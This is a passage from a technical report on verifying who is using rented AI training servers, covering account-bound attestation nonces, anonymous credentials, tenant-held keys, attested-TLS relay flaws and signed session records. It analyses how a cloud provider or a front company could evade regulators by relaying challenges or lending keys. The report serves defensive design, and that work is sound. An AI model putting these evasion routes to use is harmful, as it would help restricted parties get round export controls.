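where p is a large prime and ζ is a number derived from a label. Nobody has a practical way to work back from N to f.

The choice of label determines how much privacy the chip provides. With a new random label each time, N changes and nobody can tell whether two reports came from the same chip. If a verifier requires a fixed label, such as its own name, the same chip always gives that verifier the same N. Another verifier with a different label gets a different N, so the two cannot match their records. If an attacker extracts f from a chip and publishes it, verifiers can compute N from f and refuse any report that matches.

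If each chip had a fixed label, a regulator could count how many different chips had answered and compare the total with a threshold, without identifying any of them. With random labels, the regulator could not make that count, and it would have no identifier that could expose a relay.

Hiding the chip does not hide the customer. If C's account number is elsewhere in the report, the verifier still sees it.

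### Credentials that prove a check without a name

Similar mathematics can protect the customer's privacy. Suppose an approved body A, perhaps an accounting firm with a government licence, examines C. A then signs a credential containing C's legal name, the country of its ultimate parent's headquarters, an expiry date and a secret number known only to C. When C applies to P for an account, it gives P a zero-knowledge proof that it holds an unexpired credential from A and that the country in it is not on the restricted list. C does not hand over the credential itself. P then links the account, or C's public key, to that proof.

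P can also require a pseudonym, computed from C's secret in the same way as N above, but with P's name as the label. C would then have the same pseudonym each time it opened an account with P, so it could not use one credential to pose as ten customers. C would have an unrelated pseudonym at another provider, which protects it from having its records combined but also prevents the two providers from noticing that the same customer is just under a threshold at each of them.

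The credential is only as accurate as A's examination. If A accepted a forged document, the proof passes the error on to P, who is less likely to discover it without seeing the name. C can also still lend the credential to another company. If C changes ownership, A has to stop C from using the credential, but an ordinary revocation list would require C to show which credential it holds. One solution is to make credentials expire after a month, so C has to return to A for a new one.

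Payment could also reveal C's identity to P, because P has to bill someone and a bank transfer shows the payer's name. To remain unknown to P, C would need to pay through an intermediary, perhaps A itself.

The November 2026 rule may also largely rule out this arrangement, since it makes data centers responsible for due diligence on their own customers. A proof about the parent's headquarters would address the rule's central question, but BIS might still expect P to know whom it had investigated.

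The hardest case is an investigation. Suppose the authorities discover in September that someone used P's servers in April to train a forbidden model. P has only a pseudonym, and A knows every company it approved but not which one used that pseudonym. To let the authorities identify the company later, C can give P an encrypted copy of its name when it opens the account, along with a proof that the encrypted name is the one in the credential. P stores the copy, which an authority with the decryption key can read but P cannot.

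| Arrangement | What P learns at the start | Who can later name the customer |
|---|---|---|
| P checks C itself | C's name, documents and owners | P |
| A checks C and tells P the result | C's name and A's conclusion | P or A |
| C shows an anonymous credential | Only the facts that C proves | No one, from the credential alone |
| C adds an encrypted name | The proven facts and a text P cannot read | Whoever holds the decryption key |

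C's encrypted name stays secret only as long as the key holder chooses not to decrypt it, and the same key decrypts every customer's name. A government could divide the key among a court, a regulator and an independent privacy office, so that all three must cooperate to decrypt anything. This protects customers from one dishonest institution, but not from a law that orders all three to comply. Dividing the key also doesn't correct a poor identity check at the beginning. If C was a nominee, the investigators decrypt the nominee's name and still have to find out who gave the orders.

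## Putting the account into the attestation challenge

Once someone has verified C, the easiest way to connect its account to a hardware report is through the nonce, which the verifier has to send anyway. An account-bound nonce is a hash of a random number and an identifier for the customer's account, so the chip's signature covers both. This needs no new hardware, because the chip will sign any value of the right length.

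Suppose C rents the whole eight-GPU server directly from P, with no reseller in between and no customers of its own.

### Precedents from phones and certificates

Google used to recommend something similar for Android phones. Its SafetyNet service, now deprecated, gave an app a signed statement about the state of the phone. Google advised developers to make the nonce from a hash of the username and the time of the request. The developer's server would reconstruct the nonce and compare it with the one in the signed statement. An attacker who captured a statement could reuse it only for the same account, and if the nonce also included the details of a purchase, only for that purchase.

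Google kept the idea in Play Integrity, the service that replaced SafetyNet. Android Developers Blog (2022) gives the example of protecting a game score. The phone and the app can both be genuine and pass every check while the score is false. Developers can put a hash of the score message in the nonce, so that if someone alters the message later, it no longer matches the hash.

*Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a full protocol. It is a draft internet standard, mainly for companies that issue certificates to their own devices. The server sends a random token, the client combines it with its account key, and the device produces an attestation over the combination. The token shows that the attestation is fresh, and the key ties it to one account. In some formats, an outside authority signs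 before the account key is available, so the signature covers only the token and doesn't link the attestation to the account. The draft also recommends that the company's server require each new account to be linked to one that exists outside the protocol, which is roughly the role of KYC here.

No published protocol seems to do all this for a verified customer on a rented GPU server. The construction below combines documented parts: a nonce that the verifier can reconstruct, the fields in AMD's and NVIDIA's reports, and a rule from MITRE's framework for challenging processors and GPUs together.

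### Building the nonce

Someone has to issue the nonce. It could be P, but a regulator that has doubts about P would prefer A, the approved body that examined C. Suppose A does it. For C's account number a, A keeps a secret random number u and computes a pseudonym

Z = H(a, u)

Without u, anyone who saw Z could hash every possible account number until one matched. For each session, A then computes

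N = H(L, Z, s, e, r)

| Input | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| L, a fixed label | 16 | Separates N from hashes made for other purposes |
| Z, the pseudonym | 32 | Stands for C's account |
| s, the session number | 8 | Points to an entry in A's records |
| e, the expiry time | 8 | Tells the verifier when to stop accepting N |
| r, a random value | 32 | Makes N impossible to predict |

The inputs total 96 bytes, and SHA-256 hashes them into a 32-byte N. Each input has a fixed length because otherwise two different sets of inputs could form the same string when joined and give the same N.

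A signs N and enters it in an append-only log. Spina and colleagues propose a public log of this kind for verification results, and it would work just as well for nonces. People who read the log learn nothing about C, since they don't know r. But A can no longer pretend that N belonged to D, because A would need a second set of inputs with the same hash. If a court asks about the session, A can reveal a and u for C's account without exposing any other customer.

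A session with a five-minute expiry might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | A picks r, sets the expiry to 10:05:00, then computes, signs and logs N |
| 10:00:01 | C's software, running in a confidential virtual machine on the server, receives N and checks A's signature |
| 10:00:02 | The software gives N to each of the eight GPUs as the nonce, which for NVIDIA's GPUs is 32 bytes long |
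| 10:00:08 | The software writes N into the first half of the processor's 64-byte REPORT_DATA field, fills the rest with zeroes, and requests a report |
| 10:00:10 | The verifier receives all nine reports and records the time |
| 10:00:14 | The verifier gets the five inputs from A, recomputes N, and finds it in every report |
| 10:05:00 | N expires |

The verifier also checks certificates and measurements as usual. It needs only Z, not C's account number. If Z stays the same, the verifier can tell that the same account answered last week, which a regulator may want and C may not. A could prevent this by choosing a new u every month.

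None of the nine reports contains the time of signing, and the chips would still sign N at 10:20 or on a later day. The verifier therefore has to enforce the expiry by recording when the reports arrive and rejecting late ones. In this session, the chips must have signed between 10:00:00 and 10:00:10. The verifier should also reject a second set of reports with the same N, even before the expiry. Very short expiry times are impractical because N could expire while the verifier waits for NVIDIA's service to check the GPU evidence.

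If C opened its account with an anonymous credential, its zero-knowledge proof should include N too. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires a system that combines such a proof with the attestation of a protected program to use the same nonce and expiry for both. Otherwise an attacker could present a fresh attestation with an old proof that had not yet expired.

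### One nonce for nine reports

The processor and the GPUs sign with unrelated keys, so Spina and colleagues tie the reports together through the nonces. In their May 2026 draft, the GPU's nonce must be computed deterministically from the same inputs as the processor's nonce, so the verifier can work it out itself. The inputs might be the verifier's random challenge and a hash of the key for an encrypted connection. The draft labels its GPU section as informative, so this is guidance despite the word "must".

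Using N unchanged for all nine chips satisfies the rule. So would giving GPU number i its own nonce,

Nᵢ = H("GPU", i, N)

since the verifier can compute all eight values once it has N.

Suppose instead that the verifier accepted an independent random nonce for each chip. P could then send today's processor report from C's server with GPU reports that a different server had produced for another challenge, and each report would be valid on its own. When all the nonces come from the same inputs, those GPU reports contain the wrong nonces and the verifier rejects them.

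The rule shows that the chips answered the same challenge, but they could still be in different buildings. Anyone who has N can send it to eight GPUs somewhere else while the challenge is open. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) ties the reports together differently, by embedding NVIDIA's report in the user-data field of Intel's. That field holds only 64 bytes, far less than a GPU report, so in practice it would have to contain a hash of the report.

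C's server could use both methods. The second half of REPORT_DATA is empty in the session above, and a SHA-256 hash of the eight GPU reports would fit there exactly. The processor's signature would then cover those reports, so nobody could replace one afterwards. The software could still have received them over a network. To rule that out, the verifier needs a measurement that matches a program it knows to accept GPU reports only from the driver on the program's own machine.

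*TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, has the same goal. It defines a combined attestation result for an Intel confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA GPUs, for cases where a relying party must know that the processor, the virtual machine and the GPUs are cryptographically bound before it releases a secret.

### What a correct answer proves

If all nine reports contain N, the chips signed them after A issued it, because nobody could have known r earlier. Whoever supplied N must also have been able to query the processor from inside a virtual machine running on it, and the GPUs through their driver.

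That someone doesn't have to be C. An employee of C could forward N to D, whose software is running on the server. Or, if A accepts requests from P's systems, P could request N in C's name and answer from its own virtual machine. The verifier would see the same nine matches in both cases.

The exchange also doesn't show that C's work ran on the server. It takes a few seconds, and the GPUs could spend the rest of the month on D's training run. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a related gap inside a single machine. An enclave, a small protected program, can pass attestation even when a malicious application is calling it. The paper's design adds a trusted background program that measures the calling application and supplies evidence about it. This would help a verifier learn which software used the enclave, but not which customer the software was working for.

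The chip signs N without checking what it encodes, so the account label is only as trustworthy as the party that issued N. This matters most when P is the issuer, because a provider that wanted to hide D could compute N from C's pseudonym and answer the challenge itself, without involving an outsider.

With an independent issuer, P would have to get A to create a nonce in C's name. The log makes this riskier, especially if A shows each customer the sessions recorded under its account, because C could then notice a session it never requested. This does not help if C and P are working together, which is likely when C is a front for a restricted company.

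The protocol by Weeks and colleagues requires the client to sign its messages with the account key, so somebody holding that key must take part. This is stronger than putting an account number in N, which requires nothing from C. A key held by the tenant can partly fix that weakness.

### Relay

An account-bound nonce does not prevent a relay, in which the verifier gets a genuine answer from the wrong machine.

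In 2025, researchers published two attacks that extract secrets from protected memory by inserting a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Customers therefore have reason to prefer machines in well-guarded data centers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a relay that an attacker could use to steal data. The attacker starts a confidential virtual machine on a server that they can physically open, obtains a genuine report, and presents the report alongside certificates that a reputable organisation has published for its own machines. The verifier checks both but does not detect that they are for different machines.

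A provider evading KYC rules would have another reason to relay challenges. Suppose P has told a regulator that 100 servers are working for C, when 99 of them are working for D. P could keep C's software running on the remaining server and send it every challenge meant for the others. Each nonce would be fresh and contain C's pseudonym.

Comparing device identifiers would reveal this quickly, since the same processor and eight GPUs would keep responding. At the start of a lease, the verifier could record the processor's CHIP_ID and each GPU's identifier, and later reject responses from any other chip. Someone still has to establish that the recorded chips are the ones in C's server. Sakurai proposes using certificates issued by the organisation that manages the machine for this.

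Identifiers are not always available. The provider can mask CHIP_ID, and some reports carry a signature that isn't specific to one processor. Eisoldt and colleagues found that Amazon's AMD machines sign reports with a type of key that AMD derives from a secret dedicated to each cloud provider, so that virtual machines can move within the provider's cloud. The certificate for such a key identifies Amazon rather than a particular processor.

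Other measures make relaying harder without preventing it:

- **A short deadline.** This stops someone who has to carry N to another machine by hand. But a 32-byte number can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second, and the deadline has to leave enough time for nine reports.
- **A recorded network address.** In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, the system records the source address at the first successful attestation. This makes it more difficult to move a virtual machine to another location. A provider that controls the network could still route the relayed answers through the old address.
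- **A key that exists on only one machine.** The two enclaves in the design by Sasaki and colleagues derive the same secret key only if they run on the same machine and their developer signed them with the same key. One enclave can therefore reject evidence that someone has relayed from elsewhere. This shows that two programs share a machine, but the verifier still has to know which machine it is.

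Tying the report to an encrypted connection also helps against an attacker who sits between the verifier and the server.

Even if the right chips respond, P may have briefly taken them from D. P can easily use the processor by starting a small virtual machine on it while D's keeps running. Using the GPUs is harder because P would have to detach all eight from D's virtual machine, attach them to its own, collect the reports and return the GPUs to D, which would interrupt any training run that was using them. This becomes more disruptive the more often the verifier sends unpredictable challenges.

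### Cached reports on Azure

An account-bound nonce is useless if the customer cannot get it into the report. Eisoldt and colleagues found this problem in 2025 on Azure's AMD confidential virtual machines, which have no direct access to the security processor. A layer of Microsoft software, which they call the HCL, requested one report while the virtual machine was loading and stored it in a virtual TPM, a software imitation of a security chip. Customers could read the stored report but could not supply their own data. C would have received the same report for every N, possibly months old.

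The limitation did not affect every cloud service. Amazon's AMD machines accepted fresh data from the customer with each request, and privileged containers on Azure's confidential container service could request reports directly from the hardware.

Azure's verification service could also mislead a careless relying party. It let customers add their own data to its signed result, which showed that the result was new, but according to Eisoldt and colleagues, the hardware report behind it was still the cached one.

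The virtual TPM offered a partial way around the problem. It has its own signing key, and the cached hardware report contains a hash that covers the public half. A customer can have the virtual TPM sign a nonce with this key, according to the documentation of a software library on Lib.rs. N would then be fresh, but the chip would not have signed it, so the verifier would have to trust the Microsoft software that runs the virtual TPM.

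Azure's machines can now produce fresh hardware reports. The current documentation from Microsoft lists a 64-byte storage slot in the virtual TPM for data that the customer wants in the report. The developer hyperfinitism (2025) explained how it works in a proposed change to snpguest, a command-line tool for AMD's reports:

1. Software in the virtual machine writes 64 bytes to the slot.
2. Microsoft's layer detects this and creates a text called the runtime claims, which contains the 64 bytes, the virtual TPM's public key and some settings of the virtual machine. It sends a hash of the text to the security processor as REPORT_DATA.
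3. The security processor signs a new report.
4. Microsoft's layer stores the report and the runtime claims in a second slot.
5. The customer's software reads them from there.

The developer tested the change on an Azure machine with a third-generation AMD server processor. A library on Docs.rs has a function that does the same. Microsoft's documentation does not give a starting date, so it is unclear whether Azure added the feature after the 2025 study or already had it. Without the proposed change, snpguest could retrieve only the report from start-up, so customers who relied on it might not have known that they could get a fresh one.

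On Azure, N no longer appears in REPORT_DATA, so the verifier has to hash the runtime claims, compare the hash with REPORT_DATA, and then look for N inside the claims. C must therefore send the exact text of the claims along with the report. The proposed change to snpguest does not handle the claims, so its users would have to do so themselves.

The claims also include an identifier for the virtual machine, which an investigator could look up in Microsoft's records to find the account. But Microsoft's software writes the claims, and Eisoldt and colleagues found that customers could not verify that software, because its code was closed and they could not reproduce its measurement. At the time of the study, Microsoft was developing an open-source version, but its confidential machines did not yet use it. If P had the same design, a regulator checking P would depend on P's own software to copy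 N correctly.

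## Keys held by the tenant

The chip signs an account-bound nonce even if no one at C knows about it. With a tenant-held key, a valid answer requires a private key that C controls and P does not have.

As before, C rents the whole server directly from P. C can use a key to approve the software before the machine starts, to certify a key that the running machine has created, or to hand over a secret once the machine has passed a check.

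### A key that authorizes the launch

Before launch, an owner can supply a signed block that AMD calls an Identity Block. Without one, as Asad and colleagues explain, a dishonest hypervisor could start an altered copy of C's system, and C would discover this only from the attestation report, after the altered copy had run. With an Identity Block, the firmware will not start the altered copy. The block also holds a version number for the software. C signs the block with its private ID key and gives the block to P. Every later report from the virtual machine then contains a hash of the matching public key.

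The private key never has to enter P's data center. C could keep it in a safe and take it out only to approve a new image.

This helps a regulator who cannot interpret the measurement of a private system. Asad and colleagues note that a verifier can compare the key hashes in a report with a list of authorised signers, without knowing the expected measurement. When A verifies C, it could record the hash of C's ID key. Anyone who later finds that hash in a report knows that the software was approved with C's key, even if C has kept the software secret. C can also release a new version every week without sending the regulator each new measurement, because the key's hash stays the same.

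But the block does not specify a chip, an account, a lease or a date. P has a copy, so it can start the same image on another server, or again next year, and the firmware will accept the old signature. The reports would correctly show that C's key approved the image, even if C had stopped renting from P months earlier. A verifier could refuse old version numbers if it had the current one. A fresh nonce would show that C's image is running today, but not that C asked P to start it.

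The block does not restrict who uses the software either. If C's image accepts remote logins, D could work on C's approved system all month with a password from C. The block also covers only the processor's side of the server, and NVIDIA's reports have no field for an owner's key, so the verifier still needs related nonces to connect the eight GPUs to the approved virtual machine.

### What the big clouds allowed in early 2025

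Eisoldt and colleagues examined five services from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and none let the customer supply an identifying key at launch. Only Google's Intel machines reported measurements distinctive enough to identify a particular customer's machine.

| Service | Customer's key at launch | Distinctive measurement | Key created inside the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure virtual machines (AMD) | No | No | Yes, if the customer trusts Microsoft's verifier |
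| Azure containers (AMD) | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon virtual machines (AMD) | No | No | Yes |
| Google virtual machines (AMD) | No | No | Yes |
| Google virtual machines (Intel) | No | Yes | Yes |

The launch measurements were uninformative because they covered so little. On Amazon's machines, the chip measured only Amazon's start-up firmware, so two customers with the same firmware had the same measurement, whatever operating systems they ran. An Identity Block would not have helped much there, because C's signature would have approved Amazon's firmware, and a virtual machine running D's software on that firmware would have passed the same check.

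Measured direct boot fixes this by placing hashes of the operating system's kernel, initial files and start-up settings in a table inside the firmware, so the chip's measurement covers them too.

On Google's Intel machines too, the launch measurement covered only Google's firmware. The distinctive values were in the runtime registers, where that firmware recorded the operating system and application. The firmware was closed source, so the customer had to trust Google to record the right values. Even a distinctive measurement identifies software rather than a customer.

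Eisoldt and colleagues suggest several reasons for these gaps. Some customers cannot supply their own firmware, for technical reasons or for lack of resources, so the provider supplies it. Others use confidential computing mainly to protect their data from business partners, and regard the cloud provider as neutral.

The table describes the services as they were in early 2025, when Azure's Intel machines were still in preview. Azure's current documentation on fresh reports already differs from the study, so a customer should check each provider's documentation before assuming that launch keys are still unavailable. The limits come from the providers' services, not the chip. If P gives C the bare server, C runs the hypervisor itself and can supply an Identity Block without P's help.

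### A key created inside the machine

More encouragingly, the last column of the table shows that on all five services, software inside the machine could create a key pair and put a hash of the public key into the attestation report.

Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg describe the usual procedure in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair, requests a report that contains the hash, and sends the report to the verifier. If every check passes, the verifier knows that the key belongs to a machine with the reported hardware and software, and can open an encrypted connection to it.

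This links a key to a machine. To link it to C as well, someone has to certify the key for C's account. Suppose A issues the nonce N, as in the previous section, and also issues certificates:

1. C's software on the server creates a key pair and keeps the private half in protected memory. Call the public half K.
2. The software gives N to the eight GPUs, collects their reports, and hashes all eight together into a value G.
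3. It requests a processor report with N in the first half of REPORT_DATA and H(K, G) in the second half.
4. It writes a certificate request that contains K and signs it with the new private key.
5. An employee of C signs the request with C's account key, which C keeps on a hardware token in its office.
6. A verifies the nine reports, recomputes H(K, G) and checks both signatures. It then issues a certificate that names C's account, contains K and expires after 24 hours.

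The processor's signature shows that software on this machine submitted K. The signature on the request shows that the requester has the matching private key, and the employee's signature connects the request to C. If A did not check the account key, D's software could run on the server and get a certificate in C's name, and if A did not check the hardware reports, K could belong to a laptop.

For the rest of the day, a verifier can send the server a new nonce to sign with the certified key. This is much faster than collecting nine hardware reports, but the signature shows only that someone still has the key. The machine's software could have changed since the morning without affecting the signature.

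The IETF draft *Use of Remote Attestation with Certification Signing Requests* proposes a standard way to send attestation evidence to a certificate authority in an ordinary certificate request. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, point out that in such designs the authority checks the machine only when it issues the certificate, and later connections depend on the certified key alone. Anyone who copies that key can then pose as the machine from an ordinary computer. A 24-hour expiry time shortens the period in which a stolen key is useful, but the thief can still impersonate the machine until the certificate expires.

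An employee can sign one request a day but not thousands, and large companies constantly start and stop programs. Many of them therefore use SPIFFE, an open standard for naming programs, to issue certificates automatically. A SPIFFE name is the organisation's "trust domain" followed by a path, such as "training/server-12". In SPIRE, a common implementation, an agent on each machine proves to a central server where it is running. The agent then checks local facts about the program, such as which user account started it. The program gets a short-lived certificate only if the results of both checks match an entry an administrator has registered.

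SPIRE calls these checks attestation, but they don't have to involve a signature from a chip. The proof about the machine may be a document signed by the cloud provider, which gives a regulator who doubts P no independent evidence. The central server could ask for a hardware report instead, if it has an add-on that can verify one.

It also matters whether C or P runs the central server, because the certificate shows that the program got its name from the server's operator. An outsider still needs a separate, ordinary identity check to establish which company controls the trust domain.

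### A secret released only after a check

In the designs above, C approves an image in advance or certifies a key the machine has made. C can also withhold something the machine needs until the machine passes a check. The usual example is the key to an encrypted disk.

Scopelliti and colleagues describe five levels of attestation. At level 0, nobody checks anything. Level 1 establishes that the chip is genuine, level 2 adds the firmware, level 3 adds the core of the operating system, and level 4 adds everything else on the machine, including the applications. If the disk holds secrets, the owner has to encrypt it, and the machine should receive the key only after passing level 3. Otherwise, a tampered system could obtain the key.

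For C's server, the release might work like this:

1. The server starts a small system, and the measurements cover its firmware and core. C's disk is still locked.
2. The small system creates a temporary key pair and requests a report containing its hash and a nonce from C's key server, which C runs outside P's data center.
3. The key server verifies the report and the measurements. It can also compare CHIP_ID with the processor that C believes it is renting.
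4. The key server encrypts the disk key with the temporary public key and sends it.
5. The small system decrypts the disk key, unlocks the disk and starts C's software.

C's approval now applies to a particular machine at a particular time. An Identity Block works on any server that can start the image, but the key server can refuse a machine with the wrong CHIP_ID, or refuse every machine once the lease has ended. The key server cannot take back a secret it has already sent.

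Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* compares this arrangement with Kubernetes, a system that companies use to run software across many servers. A program in Kubernetes presents its service account to a secrets broker, which releases whatever its policy allows for that account. The broker relies on Kubernetes to assign the accounts correctly. If P operated Kubernetes for C, it could give C's service account to a program of its own. A broker that requires a hardware report can reject P's program because the program's measurement is wrong.

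An outside verifier sees none of this, so C's key server could release a signing key along with the disk key, and the machine could sign the verifier's nonce with it. A valid signature shows that C approved the machine, but only if the signing key exists nowhere else. C's key server had the key first, so C's staff could also sign from a laptop. Creating the key inside the machine avoids this problem, provided the software never exports it.

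Confidential AI calls for a long-lived secret that different machines can use, because a large company adds and removes machines over time. Sharing a secret is sensible for reading stored data, but if 50 servers share C's signing key, a signature does not show which server answered. C should therefore release a different signing key to each server.

Who runs the key server matters, as it did with SPIFFE. Cloud providers offer key storage as a service. If C used P's service, P would decide which machines received C's secrets, and the release would show P's approval rather than C's.

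### Valid identity and valid evidence from different endpoints

Suppose a verifier tries to connect to C's server and receives C's valid certificate and a fresh, valid attestation report. It still has to establish that the certificate's key, the attested machine and the other end of the connection belong together.

Most encrypted connections on the internet use a protocol called TLS, which begins with an exchange called the handshake. The client picks a new secret number a and sends the server X = g^a, where g is a publicly known value. The server picks a new secret number b and sends back Y = g^b. Both can then compute the shared secret g^ab, but an eavesdropper who sees only X and Y cannot. The server also signs the exchange with the private key that matches its certificate. The two sides derive their encryption keys from the handshake.

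Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this process. Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues (2025) explain that the client needs a guarantee that the encrypted channel ends inside the protected machine. Several designs turned out not to provide this guarantee.

A diversion attack redirects a client's connection to a machine other than the intended one. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a proposed internet standard. Both send attestation evidence where TLS would normally send the server's certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any protected machine running the same software. According to the IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), an attacker who has extracted the attestation key from one machine anywhere in the world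 can divert connections meant for a particular provider to that machine.

For KYC, diverting a verifier does harm even if nobody has broken into a machine. A verifier meant to check C's server that reaches D's instead will still get valid evidence if D runs the same public system image.

In a session relay, the client connects to the attacker's computer, and the attacker forwards the client's challenge to the genuine machine. The genuine machine produces fresh evidence, which the attacker passes back and the client accepts. The client then encrypts its data for the attacker, because the channel ends at the attacker's computer and not at the machine the evidence describes.

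Designers tried to prevent relays by mixing details of the connection into the evidence. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven versions with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The versions used a random number from the client's TLS message, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the start of the handshake, the server's public key, or combinations of these. The property they needed can be written as

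accept(E, k) ∧ produce(E, k′) ⇒ k = k′

If the client accepts evidence E on a connection with key k, and a machine produced E on a connection with key k′, then k and k′ must be the same. None of the seven versions guaranteed this for the key that protects the client's data.

Timing is part of the reason. The key for application data depends on every handshake message up to the server's last one (Sardar 2026, *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*). In these designs the machine sends its evidence before that message, so the evidence cannot cover that key. Sardar and co-workers therefore recommend attesting after the handshake is complete. In April 2026, Sardar knew of no attacks on that approach. A system may need this method anyway, since machines often need to attest repeatedly during a long connection.

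SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that these flaws affected Edgeless Systems' product Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system at length without finding the problem, and Sardar notes that the review did not use formal methods.

Developers have been moving away from these designs. The proposed standard was withdrawn on 23 July 2026, and the company Privasys switched to attesting after the handshake in early September. That month, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), a notice published on 27 September, lists only versions of Contrast before 1.16.0, which suggests that newer ones contain a fix.

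An IETF draft on uses of attestation recommends that attestation complement ordinary authentication, not replace it. It also recommends tying the evidence to the identifier that the infrastructure provider gave the machine, which would prevent diversion. This is good advice for a customer protecting its data, but a regulator investigating P has a further problem, because P assigns the identifiers. Sakurai argues that a certificate from the organisation managing the machine can help against both diversion and session relay, but here too the verifier has to trust the issuer.

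### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, a system that Gu, Chen and colleagues presented in September 2026, shows that a connection ends in an attested machine. It requires no changes to the application or its TLS software.

An attacker can pose as the server and read a client's request in two ways. The first is to control a protected machine that the client's policy accepts and also have the server's certificate key. The second is to copy the secret needed to receive the data, which lets the attacker use an ordinary computer. In some designs, one private key both proves the server's identity and appears in the attestation evidence, so an attacker who steals it has everything needed for the second method.

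TLSLatch therefore ties the evidence to Y, the server's public value for the current connection. The evidence contains

t = H(role, group, Y)

where the role is "server" and the group identifies the mathematical setting of the exchange. The system consists of two programs:

- **An observer on the server** watches the handshake messages that the machine sends and records which local connection produced each Y. It produces evidence only for a Y that it has seen, and never for one that a requester supplies.
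- **A gate on the client** lets the first handshake message through and then holds back everything else the client sends. It computes t from the Y that the client received and compares it with the evidence. If they match, the gate opens and stays out of the way. If not, it discards the waiting data.

A stolen certificate key is useless by itself. If the attacker substitutes its own public value, the observer will not attest to it. If the attacker forwards the server's real Y, the client accepts the connection, but the attacker cannot read the data because it does not know b.

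This differs from the advice of Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, who argue that, to prevent relays, evidence must depend on a secret shared by both ends. Y is public, so TLSLatch relies on the observer to identify Y's origin correctly, and on the server's operating system and TLS software to keep b inside the machine. The client has to check the measurements of all this software. A regulator can do that for a published image, but not for one that C keeps private.

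Gu, Chen and colleagues ran the server in a confidential virtual machine on a processor from the Chinese company Hygon, and tested three kinds of client:

| Client | Time for a 1 KB request | Extra time for 64 MB, compared with ordinary TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 6.09 ms | 4.6% |
| Windows | 13.04 ms | 1.7% |
| macOS | 10.53 ms | 0.4% |

TLSLatch added between 2.89 and 5.84 milliseconds to the small request. Most of the delay occurs at the start of a connection, so it hardly matters for large transfers. On Linux, a version of TLS with attestation built in took 6.10 milliseconds for the same small request, so leaving the TLS software unmodified added almost no delay.

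The chip is the bottleneck on busy servers. It takes about 3.4 milliseconds to produce one report, so it can produce fewer than 300 a second. With 64 requests running at once, TLSLatch handled 271 requests per second. A batch mode, in which one report covers many connections, handled 2,894, or 94% of the rate of ordinary TLS. With a report every five seconds, though, the oldest connection in a batch waited more than four seconds for confirmation, and by then its data had already gone out. A regulator's verifier that connects once an hour could easily use the normal mode.

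TLSLatch attests once, at the start of each connection, so requests sent hours later rely on that first check. The security argument for TLSLatch covers only full handshakes, not the shortened ones TLS allows for returning clients.

TLSLatch could strengthen the certified key described earlier. If the server uses C's certificate and TLSLatch accepts the connection, the verifier knows that something with access to C's certificate key is answering from an attested machine. Someone who steals the key but has no acceptable machine would fail. However, D has an acceptable machine, since P rents out many identical ones. If C gives D the key, D's server will pass every check.

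### What possession of a key proves

To conclude from a valid signature that C made it, the verifier must assume that nobody else could use the key.

C can let D use its key without giving the key away. Suppose C keeps its account key on a hardware token that makes copying impossible. Whenever D needs a signature, it sends C a message, and an employee of C plugs in the token and signs. The token works as intended, since the key never leaves C's office, but the verifier receives a valid signature while D uses the server.

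If someone copies the key, C and the copier can both produce valid signatures. C's records might reveal the copy, for example if the key signed something while C's office was closed. For a key created inside a machine, the verifier can look for a measurement of software known never to export keys. If the image is private, the verifier has to take C's word that the software doesn't export them.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues add that valid evidence can include a public key without showing that only one party has the matching private key. The chip does not check how the software made the key. If the software used poor random numbers, an outsider might be able to guess the private key. They cite a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return values that were not random enough while reporting success.

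Delegation is harder to rule out because it is normal. A company cannot sign anything itself, so a person or program always signs on its behalf. The KYC check may have identified C's directors, while the key is held by an administrator C hired last week, a contractor, or a script that runs every night. All of them may have C's permission. The signature identifies C's account and the company that A verified, but not the person or program that made it. C might require a fingerprint for each signature, which would link it to one employee, but that employee could still be signing for D or for a customer of C.

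The two cases also differ in what the verifier is likely to learn, because C has good reason to report a theft it discovers and revoke the key, but good reason to keep quiet about lending it.

C would be more careful with a key that also controlled its bank payments and stored data, because anyone who borrowed it could empty the account or delete the files. A regulator could encourage this by requiring the attestation key to be the one that controls the cloud account. An established company would then hesitate to lend its key, but a shell company that exists only to rent servers for someone else has no money or files to protect.

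## Signed records of who used a machine and when

An attestation report or a signed nonce covers one moment, but C has its server from March to June. To show that C had it for the whole period, someone has to keep session records, which are signed entries that connect an account, a key and a device between two stated times.

### What goes into a record

No published standard seems to define such a record for rented AI servers. One that builds on the account-bound nonce and the tenant-held key could have these fields:

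| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| Account pseudonym | Z, which stands for C's account |
| Device identifiers | The GPU's identifier and the processor's CHIP_ID |
| Tenant key | A hash of the public key K |
| Measurement | The hashes of firmware and software from the reports |
| Start and end | The period that the record covers |
| Report hash | A hash of the attestation reports collected for that period |
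| Previous hash | The hash that links the record to the one before it |

If the software makes one record a minute for each GPU, it makes 24 × 60 = 1,440 records per GPU each day, or 11,520 for the eight-GPU server. At about 300 bytes each, a day's records take up less than 4 MB. But nobody can check a report from its hash alone, so someone also has to store the reports.

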